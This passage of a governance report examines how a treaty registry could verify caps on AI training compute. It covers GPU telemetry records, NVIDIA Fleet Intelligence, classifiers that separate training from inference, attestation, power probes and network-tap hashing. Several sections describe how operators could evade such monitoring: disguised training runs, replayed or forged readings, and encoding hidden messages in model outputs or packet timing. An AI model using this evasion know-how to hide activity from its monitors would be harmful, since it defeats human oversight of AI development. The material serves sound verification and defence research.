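Rahman and Tajdari used this kind of check on a small scale. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they compared the power that the GPU reported with measurements from a smart plug. A data centre could make the same comparison with rack meters. The electricity company's meter is especially useful because the operator does not own it, although a site with its own gas turbines can bypass it.

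How much a meter can catch depends on how well the registry can predict normal consumption. The building with 20,000 H100s draws about 20 megawatts. If the prediction is accurate to within 5%, an extra megawatt could go unnoticed, enough for about 1,000 more H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24, so the meter is good protection only if the cap is high.

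Cooling offers a second check, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. For water cooling:

heat in watts = water flow in kilograms per second × 4,186 × temperature rise in °C

Removing the 14 megawatts of heat from 20,000 H100s takes about 330 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. Cooling readings respond slowly, so they are better for checking daily totals than for tracking a job from minute to minute. They are useful mainly because an operator who falsifies the power readings must also make the water flow and temperatures match.

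### A minimum record

The registry doesn't need every reading that a data centre can produce. Each chip could send one record per minute with six fields:

- *Chip identity.* The registry needs a permanent number for each chip to avoid counting it twice and to notice if it disappears or turns up elsewhere. The chip's model follows from the number, and with it the peak speed.
- *Site.* Rules on cluster size depend on which chips are together. The registry should assign the site number itself and check it during inspections. Signal delay can provide a rough test between visits. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports, citing Reuters, that NVIDIA's software uses such delays to infer a chip's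 country or region. That cannot establish which building it is in.
- *Time.* The record needs a start time, an end time and a running number that makes gaps visible. Gaps matter because a large cluster can reach a low cap within hours.
- *Activity summary.* This would contain the average, minimum and maximum of the nine counters, tensor-core activity and NVLink traffic. An average alone could make a chip that alternates between full load and idleness look like one that works steadily at half load.
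- *Job reference.* The operator would use one code for all work on the same model, including interrupted runs and later training. The code can be a random number, so it need not name the customer or the model.
- *Signature.* Without the chip's cryptographic signature, the record is a text file that the operator could have typed or edited. The signature cannot make the job reference true, because the chip would be signing a code that the operator supplied.

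Network and building data would go in a separate record for each site, since most of it doesn't describe a single chip. Each record should include the amount of traffic between groups of machines and to other sites, as well as data on electricity and cooling.

One-minute records are frequent enough to show daily patterns, interruptions and the total amount of work, but too coarse to show most of what happens within a training step. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on readings taken every second, so their results may not carry over to one-minute summaries. However, finer readings disclose more about the operator's work. To limit this disclosure, the operator could keep the one-second readings on site for a few months, and the registry could request them only when a summary looks wrong.

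### How much data this produces

Even the full stream of readings is manageable. If 100,000 GPUs each report nine values per second, at 4 bytes per value:

100,000 × 9 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 311 gigabytes per day

That is 3.6 megabytes per second, about as much as one or two high-quality video streams. The total leaves out labels, which would add 16 bytes per reading for the chip's identity and 8 for the time, raising it to 518 gigabytes per day. A 64-byte signature on every reading would bring it to about 1.07 terabytes. Signatures would then take up more space than the measurements, which is a good reason to sign once a minute instead.

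The minimum record is much smaller. Eleven measures with three values each take 132 bytes, and the other five fields take about 108, so a record is about 240 bytes. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 35 gigabytes per day. A registry covering 10 million GPUs would receive about 3.5 terabytes per day, which an ordinary commercial storage system can handle. The staff who investigate odd readings would probably cost more than the storage.

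### The nearest working system

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already collects much of this. NVIDIA first announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the power use, temperature, utilisation and faults of a customer's GPUs. NVIDIA stressed that the software could read data but not change how a GPU works, and that its chips contain no kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

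Customers install a program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. The service is free, and NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so customers can check what it collects. The agent supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPUs, but attestation, in which the chip signs evidence about its firmware and configuration, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A registry that relied on this system could therefore monitor H100s, which are Hopper chips, but could not get signed evidence from them.

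By default, the agent sends readings every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration* page. The agent can cover NVLink, Ethernet and InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each GPU's serial number and unique identifier, the server's network addresses and details of its disks. A registry could do without the disk details.

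Fleet Intelligence can also produce an inventory report that outsiders can check. The report lists when each server joined and left the system, according to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* page, and NVIDIA can sign the file so that anyone with its public key can detect later changes. The signature proves that the file came from NVIDIA's service, but not that the operator enrolled every server or that the servers sent true readings.

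On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, half as many as in the larger example cluster above. The company also said it would continue to check shipped products at customers' sites.

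The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet congressional committees in private. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that lawmakers were examining whether the company had done enough to keep its best chips out of China. NVIDIA therefore had a strong reason to present the tool as a solution. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that it specified no penalties for refusing.

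### How it differs from a treaty registry

Fleet Intelligence sends its data to NVIDIA, which sells chips to the companies it monitors and has to obey American law. A Chinese or European operator might reasonably worry about who else could see the readings. An international registry would have to answer to all its members and apply the same rules to American clusters, whereas NVIDIA's new requirement covers only foreign neoclouds.

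Fleet Intelligence also serves different purposes, helping owners keep their machines working and helping the United States enforce export controls. Export controls depend mainly on each chip's identity and location, so the system has little need to record which chips are training the same model. NVIDIA's list of machine data has no field for a job, and NVIDIA advertises that the service works with any scheduler. As it stands, the system would be much more useful for a cap on cluster size than for a cap on training runs.

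Customers also control much of what they send. They can reduce the reports to one a day, leave out the measurements or turn off individual parts of the agent. The sample settings on NVIDIA's configuration page turn off "dcgm-prof", which appears to be the component for detailed counters such as tensor-core activity. According to NVIDIA's enrolment instructions, whoever enrols a server also sets its location label, the "compute zone", and can overwrite it later. This flexibility makes sense in a maintenance tool, but a registry would need fixed minimum settings and an alert whenever somebody changed them.

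A registry could still reuse the agent, because its Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, 2026) lets others modify and redistribute it. The agent can also write its readings to local files instead of sending them over the internet, which might suit sites that refuse a permanent outside connection. The registry's developers would mainly have to add the job reference, sign the readings and replace NVIDIA's cloud service with their own.

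The history of Fleet Intelligence may make governments more cautious about joining. In less than a year, NVIDIA turned it from an optional maintenance service into a requirement for some foreign customers, with export enforcement as a new purpose. The agent remained read-only throughout, so a treaty would need to limit how the registry may use the data as well as what its software can do.

### Google, AMD and Huawei chips

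Other manufacturers have their own monitoring tools. AMD SMI reports utilisation, memory use, power, temperature and clock speeds for AMD's GPUs. Huawei has a similar tool, npu-smi, for its Ascend AI chips. Google provides measurements such as utilisation and memory use for its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) through its cloud monitoring service.

These tools provide the basic readings, but a registry could not simply add them together. Manufacturers define "utilisation" differently, and a reading of 80% on one chip may represent more or less arithmetic than 80% on another. The registry would have to run known jobs on each type of chip to learn how to interpret that chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari did this for nine GPU models, all made by NVIDIA.

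Google designs TPUs and runs large numbers of them in its own data centres, so the company under inspection would also control the chip design, the monitoring software and the scheduler. Other governments might distrust readings from Huawei's chips because a Chinese manufacturer installed the signing keys, just as China might distrust readings from NVIDIA's. In both cases, electricity, cooling and network measurements become more important, because inspectors can take them with equipment that the chip's manufacturer did not make.

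## Telling training from other work by telemetry

A ban on training is enforceable only if the registry can recognise training, which would also make a cap on training compute much easier to check. No counter on the chip directly measures whether it is training a model, so the registry would have to infer this from patterns in the readings.

### The physical signature of training

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of text. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors. The weight update then changes the weights slightly, and the next step begins. Inference consists only of forward passes, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the same model on it.

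Rahman and Tajdari argue that this gives the monitor a lasting advantage. A developer can move the extra energy use around or train less, but cannot avoid it entirely, because training requires the weight updates that cause it.

Training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as inference, but the registry doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip that runs inference on three times as much text uses roughly as much energy as one that trains. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte that the chip moves to or from its memory, can also be similar for training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the intensity of each. In 101 of them, or 35%, it was within the range typical of training. One of the closest matches was prefill, the stage in which a chatbot processes the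 user's prompt.

The timing of the work distinguishes training better than the amount does. Each training step ends with a weight update, which is limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of one H200 with an external probe and found that this update was the most distinctive feature of training.

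In a large run, the dips occur on all the chips together, because they must combine their weight corrections before any can start the next step. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting power supplies from these swings, a large training cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the high-power part at 55–80% of each cycle. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs that start and stop at different times, so its total load changes over minutes or hours.

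However, a regular rhythm in power draw doesn't prove that a cluster is training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled detection by a meter outside the machines and found that other work with a similar cycle caused false alarms. A cluster can also draw steady power while training. Big power swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so operators have legitimate reasons to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that eliminated the training pulses on a very large cluster for these reasons.

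### How well a classifier recognises it

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a test of whether the nine basic counters contain enough of this signature to identify training. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times, which took about 117 GPU-hours, and read the counters once a second. They used nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. They disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

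They divided the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether the variation repeated at regular intervals. They then used labelled examples to build a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees (here, 400). Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, and the forest combines the results into a probability that the chip was training.

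The version of the classifier proposed for actual use works in two stages. It first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. The second stage relies on the shape and timing of the readings. It ignores absolute levels of power and memory use because a classifier trained on them might learn only how many watts a particular chip draws when it runs a particular model.

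With 30-second windows, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows as training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows.

Rahman and Tajdari always tested the classifier on runs it had not been trained on, but its training data could include other runs of the same program. A registry would often have to classify programs that were not in the training data. When they withheld every run of a program from training, in a test that used only undisguised work, average accuracy was 97.6%. The classifier had evidently learned more than patterns specific to particular programs.

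The classifier also transferred well to unfamiliar hardware. It was built from eight GPU models at a time and tested on the ninth. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine held-out models and above 99% on the other, the B200. These scores are probably higher than the overall 98.2% because that figure includes the disguised runs. Classifiers built from a single GPU model did less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they were built on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but those built on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A registry would therefore need labelled readings from a range of data-centre chips.

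Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Scher and Thiergart's report on verifying AI agreements. The institute has an interest in showing that verification can work, but Rahman and a coauthor made the code for their workloads available and asked other researchers to try to defeat the classifier.

### Results on disguised training

The disguised runs used techniques from 20 families. Rahman and Tajdari developed these techniques over five rounds, alternately devising new disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. To test the classifier on new disguises, they withheld each family from training in turn.

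Average accuracy on these unseen families was 95.2% without the hardest ones and 92.2% with them. It was at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the worst class, where the evader could examine the previous version of the classifier.

The averages give each family equal weight, but a government that wanted to cheat would look for the technique that worked best. Against the most successful family in the test, the classifier missed more than half of the training. But the multi-GPU result is more relevant to large runs, because nobody can train a leading model on one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the most effective disguises would waste too much computing to be practical at that scale, although they did not test those disguises on large runs.

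They describe the worst class as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. For an international registry, it might be closer to normal. An accused government will want to know how the registry reached its conclusion, and a member state could reasonably demand to examine the classifier before signing. The registry could publish its method and keep the current trained version secret, but an accused government would then have to accept the result of a program it could not inspect.

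All of these results also assume that the counters' readings are genuine.

### Why most alarms could be false

At a 3.06% false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common forbidden training is. Suppose operators have declared a group of clusters for inference only, and 1% of the monitored windows contain forbidden training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 contain forbidden training, and the classifier detects about 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. The registry receives about 402 alarms, and about one in four is correct.

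The rarer the violation, the worse this gets:

| Windows with forbidden training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows labelled as training were training. False alarms were a small share of those windows because 62% of the runs in their collection were training. A registry should expect a much lower share of correct labels if most operators obey the rules, because fewer of the runs it checks would be training.

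A cluster of 20,000 GPUs produces 57.6 million separate 30-second windows per day. If it ran only inference, a 3.06% error rate would generate about 1.8 million false alarms daily, too many for the registry to write to the operator about each one.

The registry could require a higher probability before raising an alarm. Suppose this cut the false-positive rate to a tenth of its previous level while recall fell to 90%. With forbidden training in 1% of windows, three in four alarms would be correct. These figures are invented, and the real trade-off would depend on the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would prefer the opposite setting, which catches every run even if it also raises more false alarms. That makes sense only if the registry has an easy way to sort the alarms afterwards.

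### What repeated readings add

The cheapest way is to wait for more readings. A training run that matters lasts for hours at least and usually for weeks, so the registry doesn't have to decide after 30 seconds. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a chip is training by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate:

0.989 / 0.0306 ≈ 32

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. One alarm raises them to 32 to 99, which is the one-in-four chance found above. If the errors were independent and the chip was doing the same kind of work throughout, a second alarm in a row would raise the probability to 91% and a third to 99.7%.

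The errors are not independent, however, partly because Rahman and Tajdari started a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half of their readings. A power spike that causes an error in one window is likely to be in the next one too. The registry could avoid this repetition by using windows that don't overlap.

False alarms often come from the nature of the job, and taking more readings does less to correct these. For example, when a company uses a model to summarise millions of documents overnight, the chips process long texts in large, regular batches, and the readings may resemble training. If the classifier mistakes this job for training at midnight, it will probably do so at 3 a.m. too, and on every other chip doing the same job, so a thousand alarms from the job are not much more informative than one.

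Suppose that 1% of the chips not used for training run jobs that always look like training, and that occasional random errors on the rest bring the total false-positive rate to 3.06%. Repeated readings soon clear the random errors, but the 1% of lookalikes remain, and they are about as numerous as the chips that are really training. However long the registry waits, only about half of the chips it suspects will be training.

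Rahman and Tajdari partly accounted for this similarity by never putting windows from the same run in both the data used to build the classifier and the data used to test it. But their error rates are per window, and a registry would need to know how many non-training jobs look like training for hours. Their data included fewer than 60 distinct non-training programs, too few to estimate how common such jobs are across the world's data centres.

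It would therefore make sense for the registry to investigate jobs instead of windows. It could ask the operator about a suspicious job once, have the operator run it again while inspectors watched, and add the readings to its labelled examples. Other kinds of evidence would help too, because they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, the overnight summary job may have the same power pattern as training, but its machines don't need to exchange hundreds of gigabits of weight corrections every second.

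### Timed puzzles and detailed profiling

Two other methods give the registry evidence that does not come from the basic counters, but neither was designed to separate training from inference.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for a method that could work even if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its server. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if another program is using the chip. The researchers used three kinds of puzzle to stress different parts of the chip: a search that thousands of small processing units can share, a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, and a set of large matrix multiplications.

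In one experiment, a T4, an older data-centre GPU, solved search puzzles while also running a language model. It took longest with a 7-billion-parameter model, less time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the least time with no model running.

Their fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills part of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs the data. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of this data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's main memory. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to fit beside the data, so running it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

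These experiments provide evidence that a chip is busy, but not of what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside inference but not training, and they did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, the memory test leaves only 20 gigabytes for the operator's work, and the continuous puzzles noticeably slowed the language models. The method isn't read-only, because the registry would be giving the chips work and slowing down the operator's jobs. It would be most useful for checking chips that the operator has declared idle, because there would be no legitimate work to slow down.

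WAVE, the profiling system from the previous section, checks the size of a model during inference. The developers' code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes one test of whether a model is at least as large as claimed and another of whether it is at most as large as claimed. A cloud customer could use the first to check that the provider had not substituted a smaller, cheaper model. Neither test checks for changes to the weights.

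WAVE's 13- to 54-fold slowdown rules out continuous monitoring, but an operator might accept an occasional spot check. Checking ten seconds of normal work would take two to nine minutes. A similar check during training could help confirm a developer's declared parameter count, but the tests on the code page cover only inference.

### From eight GPUs to a large cluster

Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used eight GPUs in a single server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. A training run for a frontier (most advanced) model uses tens of thousands of GPUs in thousands of servers.

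Detection may become easier at that scale because the chips have to coordinate more, and the resulting power swings are big enough to worry grid engineers. The registry can also compare thousands of chips, whereas Rahman and Tajdari could examine at most eight at once. They expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because of its heavy communication, but this is still a prediction. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the absence of real-world data on fluctuations in data centres' power demand, so even the engineers who study the swings rely partly on models. The biggest inference jobs may also become harder to distinguish from training, because a very large model needs several servers just to answer questions, and these have to exchange data constantly.

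The limited range of non-training work tested is perhaps a bigger gap than the limited number of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test predictive analytics, large data-processing jobs or inference for many simultaneous users. Chatbot clusters mainly serve many users at once, so the false-positive rate for the most common kind of declared inference cluster is unknown.

The one-minute summaries in the minimum record are also too coarse for computing some of the classifier's statistics, which compare readings one, two or five seconds apart. Rahman and Tajdari did not test whether such summaries could still identify chips whose stored one-second readings should be examined.

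Reinforcement learning is a more basic difficulty. Rahman and Tajdari include ordinary supervised training and fine-tuning in their list of training runs but don't mention reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the work on leading models. In reinforcement learning, some chips may only generate attempts at a task, and even a perfect classifier would label their work as inference. That label would be accurate, but if the cap included the attempts, the registry would miss most of the run's computation.

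### Detecting training does not show a breach of the cap

Under a complete ban on training, one confirmed detection would establish a violation. Most proposals would allow training below a certain amount of compute, so the registry would also need to know the size of the run. The classifier cannot provide this, because it labels telemetry windows as training whether a company is spending an afternoon adapting a small model to its customer emails or is halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP.

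The labels could still improve the estimate of a cluster's training compute. Without them, the registry has to assume that every chip trains at full speed, so 20,000 H100s might reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. If the registry could trust the classifier, and the classifier labeled only a tenth of the chip-hours as training, the registry could extend that period to 580 days.

If the cap is low, the classifier's errors alone would use up the allowance. Suppose the 20,000 chips run only inference, and the registry counts every window labelled as training at the chips' full speed. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the cluster would appear to do about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training per year. False positives alone would take more than five years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but 19 days to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

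## Forged readings and undeclared clusters

Even a perfect classifier would not help the registry if an operator sent invented readings or never registered the cluster. The registry has to know where each reading came from to catch false data, and it needs evidence from outside the telemetry system, such as factory records or satellite images, to notice an unregistered cluster. Read-only access provides neither, because it shows the registry only what the operator's machines send.

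A cheating operator will forge readings or run an undeclared cluster, whichever is easier. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, so perfect signatures on every registered chip do little good if a state can secretly buy 20,000 more.

### How an operator could falsify telemetry

A GPU measures its own power draw, but the reading passes through a driver, a monitoring library and a reporting program, all running on the operator's server. Someone with full control of the server can replace any of them with a version that returns false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp describe how an operator could invent the values or replay a recording of a permitted job while running a hidden one. A replay is harder to detect because the readings are real and have the right patterns. A better classifier would not help, since it would identify the recorded job rather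 than the hidden one.

Comparing the counters with the building's electricity meter and cooling system would catch a clumsy forgery. But an operator could train a model while replaying readings from an inference job that used about the same power. The building's totals would match the replayed readings, so the registry would see only inference.

The danger is smaller if the cheat is a cloud customer. Rahman and Tajdari explain that a customer can disguise a job but doesn't control the host's operating system or hardware, so an honest cloud provider would still collect true readings. But a treaty registry has to check the providers themselves, and perhaps governments that are helping them. For this harder case, Rahman and Tajdari say the monitoring system needs three protections rooted in the hardware.

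### A protected path from the chip to the registry

The monitoring program first needs a source of readings that the operator can't alter. It currently gets them from the ordinary driver. Rahman and Tajdari suggest reading them through the GPU's firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, or from a sealed area next to it that the server's other software can't change. Neither method protects the sensors themselves. Someone who modifies the power-measuring components on the circuit board could cause unmodified firmware to report a wrong figure, so the registry would also need seals or inspections that reveal physical tampering.

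The chip's signature would reveal any edit made to a record before it reaches the registry, but not when the chip produced the record. If the operator saves a record from Tuesday, when the cluster was lightly used, and sends it again on Friday, the signature is still valid. To prevent this, the registry can issue a new random number for each reporting period, which the chip must include in the record before signing it. The registry would then reject Tuesday's record on Friday because it contains Tuesday's number. An operator who refuses incoming connections could fetch the number from a public source, which would keep the registry's access read-only.

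The last protection is verified monitoring software. An operator could leave the counters and signatures alone and replace the program that interprets the readings. Rahman and Tajdari give the example of a substitute classifier that labels every job as inference. They propose secure boot, in which a chip checks that software carries an approved signature before running it. The registry could run the classifier on its own computers, so that it would have to verify only the program that collects the readings and prepares the one-minute summaries.

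Rahman and Tajdari have not built any of this. They show experimentally what a registry could learn from genuine counters, and leave hardware engineers to make the counters trustworthy.

### What attestation proves

Attestation lets the registry check remotely which software a chip is running. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings, signs it with its private key and sends it to the registry, which compares it with a list of approved versions. If the fingerprint matches one of them, the registry knows that a chip holding that key reported running that firmware.

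Firmware attestation is useful but narrow. The approved firmware may have a flaw that lets the operator take control after the check. Attestation also doesn't prove that the current job is legal, or that the building contains no other chips. And someone with a stolen key could use an ordinary computer to impersonate the chip.

Baker and colleagues want secure boot that an operator cannot secretly disable, with random inspections for signs of tampering unless the chip can resist it. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced related security features, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable and say that operators may have to replace insecure chips. A registry that required attestation through Fleet Intelligence would have to exclude every H100.

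A rival state also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which normally installs the keys and decides which firmware the chip will accept. For China, the greater risk is probably that NVIDIA could approve special firmware that under-reports the work done on American clusters, and the firmware's signatures would be valid. Chinese officials might also worry that the American government would order NVIDIA to approve firmware that sends extra data out of Chinese clusters.

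Baker and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the manufacturer to a verifier that both sides accept. This would not remove a backdoor in the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. One possible attack is to swap a piece of silicon inside the chip's package, which no software update can undo.

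### Instruments that the verifier owns

The registry could avoid relying on the chip maker's keys by measuring the cluster with its own equipment. In an experiment with one H200, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the GPU's power cables. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so it doesn't need to connect to the computer or run any software on it.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the tests used models that were not in its training data. The probe took ten million measurements per second, but accuracy barely fell when they reduced the rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 per second. At two bytes per measurement, probes on 20,000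 GPUs would then produce about 1.6 gigabytes per second instead of 400.

To fool the probe, an operator has to change what the GPU does, because editing a file won't work. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises. The exception was a method that updates only a small set of added weights and hides the updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a weight update.

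Training slowed by 28–69%, depending on the disguise and the model. With the same slowdown, the 146-day run in the earlier example would take between 203 and 476 days. That delay would hurt a company racing its competitors, though a government might accept it.

The probe responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure steady power draw or total energy use. To check compute caps, a registry would still need an ordinary power meter to estimate how much work the chip did. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU, so they don't know how well the method works on other chips. Their largest model had 21 billion parameters.

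Somebody also has to enter the data centre to install the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably need continuous monitoring on site and protection against tampering with the probes, a problem nuclear inspectors also face with their instruments. Fitting probes to only some of the chips would save money. If inspectors placed 100 probes at random among 20,000 GPUs, a job on 1,000 of the GPUs would have only about a 0.6% chance of avoiding them all. But the operator could see where the probes were and run the job elsewhere, so inspectors would have to move them without warning or monitor every chip.

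### Recording a cluster's outside traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. A trained model is of limited use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building. They therefore want to record everything that enters or leaves, so that the verifier can later check the operator's account of its work against the record.

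A device on each outside connection would calculate a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and requires the operator to send the matching data to a secure computing facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

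The registry doesn't have to check every record. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of them, a random check of 3,200 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The verifier fears that a processor supplied by the operator would leave out some traffic, and the operator fears that one supplied by the verifier would leak secrets. In this design, the verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and the operator controls a separate stage that passes them on. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical cables, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check whether the operator altered them.

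Preventing hidden messages is harder. An operator could encode information in unused parts of a data packet or in the tiny delays between packets. To prevent this, the device would overwrite the unused parts and release packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random values, each side would commit to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device would combine the two so that neither side can choose the result. The system would no longer be strictly read-only, because it would change and slightly delay the cluster's traffic. A device that only calculated hashes would be read-only, but operators could still hide information in these ways.

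The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same text, so the check has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use those differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that generates 2,000 tokens per GPU per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That is their worst case, and software that makes inference exactly repeatable would reduce it.

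The device would not detect forbidden training inside the building. A company could train a model there, use it for research on site and smuggle out a few short but valuable findings. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out other connections, including radio transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the design remains untested.

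### Evidence from machines and people

Baker and colleagues sort the ways of verifying an AI agreement into six layers. The three technical layers match the methods discussed so far.

| Layer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A chip attests its firmware | The other side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
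| Physical sensors | The power probe of Gargiulo and Kulp | Checking declared work probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | A technician reports an unlisted server hall | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors compare engineers' accounts of a project | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | An agency intercepts an order for chips | Other countries cannot easily check the claim |

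Baker and colleagues designed each layer to provide evidence on its own, so that if one failed, the others would still work. They think operators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

Whistleblowers are especially valuable for finding a missing cluster, because sensors only cover buildings where someone has installed them. A large secret data centre needs electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. They cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after their information led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. A state hiding a military project can threaten its staff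 much more seriously than a bank can, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews.

### Following chips from the factory

The more systematic way to look for missing clusters is to count chips. The registry would start with the number of AI chips that factories have made, subtract those in registered clusters, in storage, in transit or destroyed, and try to locate the rest. It could compare production records with sales, sales with customs records, and customs records with the chips inspectors find. If the factories shipped 100,000 chips and the manufacturer reported selling 98,000, the registry would need an explanation for the other 2,000.

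Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. They point to TSMC, which also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. Memory sales offer a check on the processor count because each type of chip uses a known amount of memory.

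Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of data centres covered only 15% of the total. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would still be unaccounted for after further work, enough to fill 50 clusters of 20,000 chips. Even if the registry lost track of only 1% of the total, about 200,000 chips would be missing.

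Smuggling adds to the gap, because the record of a legal sale doesn't show where the chip went next. Regular location checks could help if every registered chip had to respond to them. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but the missed checks would give the registry a reason to investigate. Chips also miss checks when they break, so operators would have to keep broken chips or prove that they had destroyed them.

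Inspectors can check a site's chip list without examining every chip. If 1% of the 20,000 chips listed at a site are missing, looking for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers gives about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The visit has to be a surprise, or the operator can borrow chips from another site for the day.

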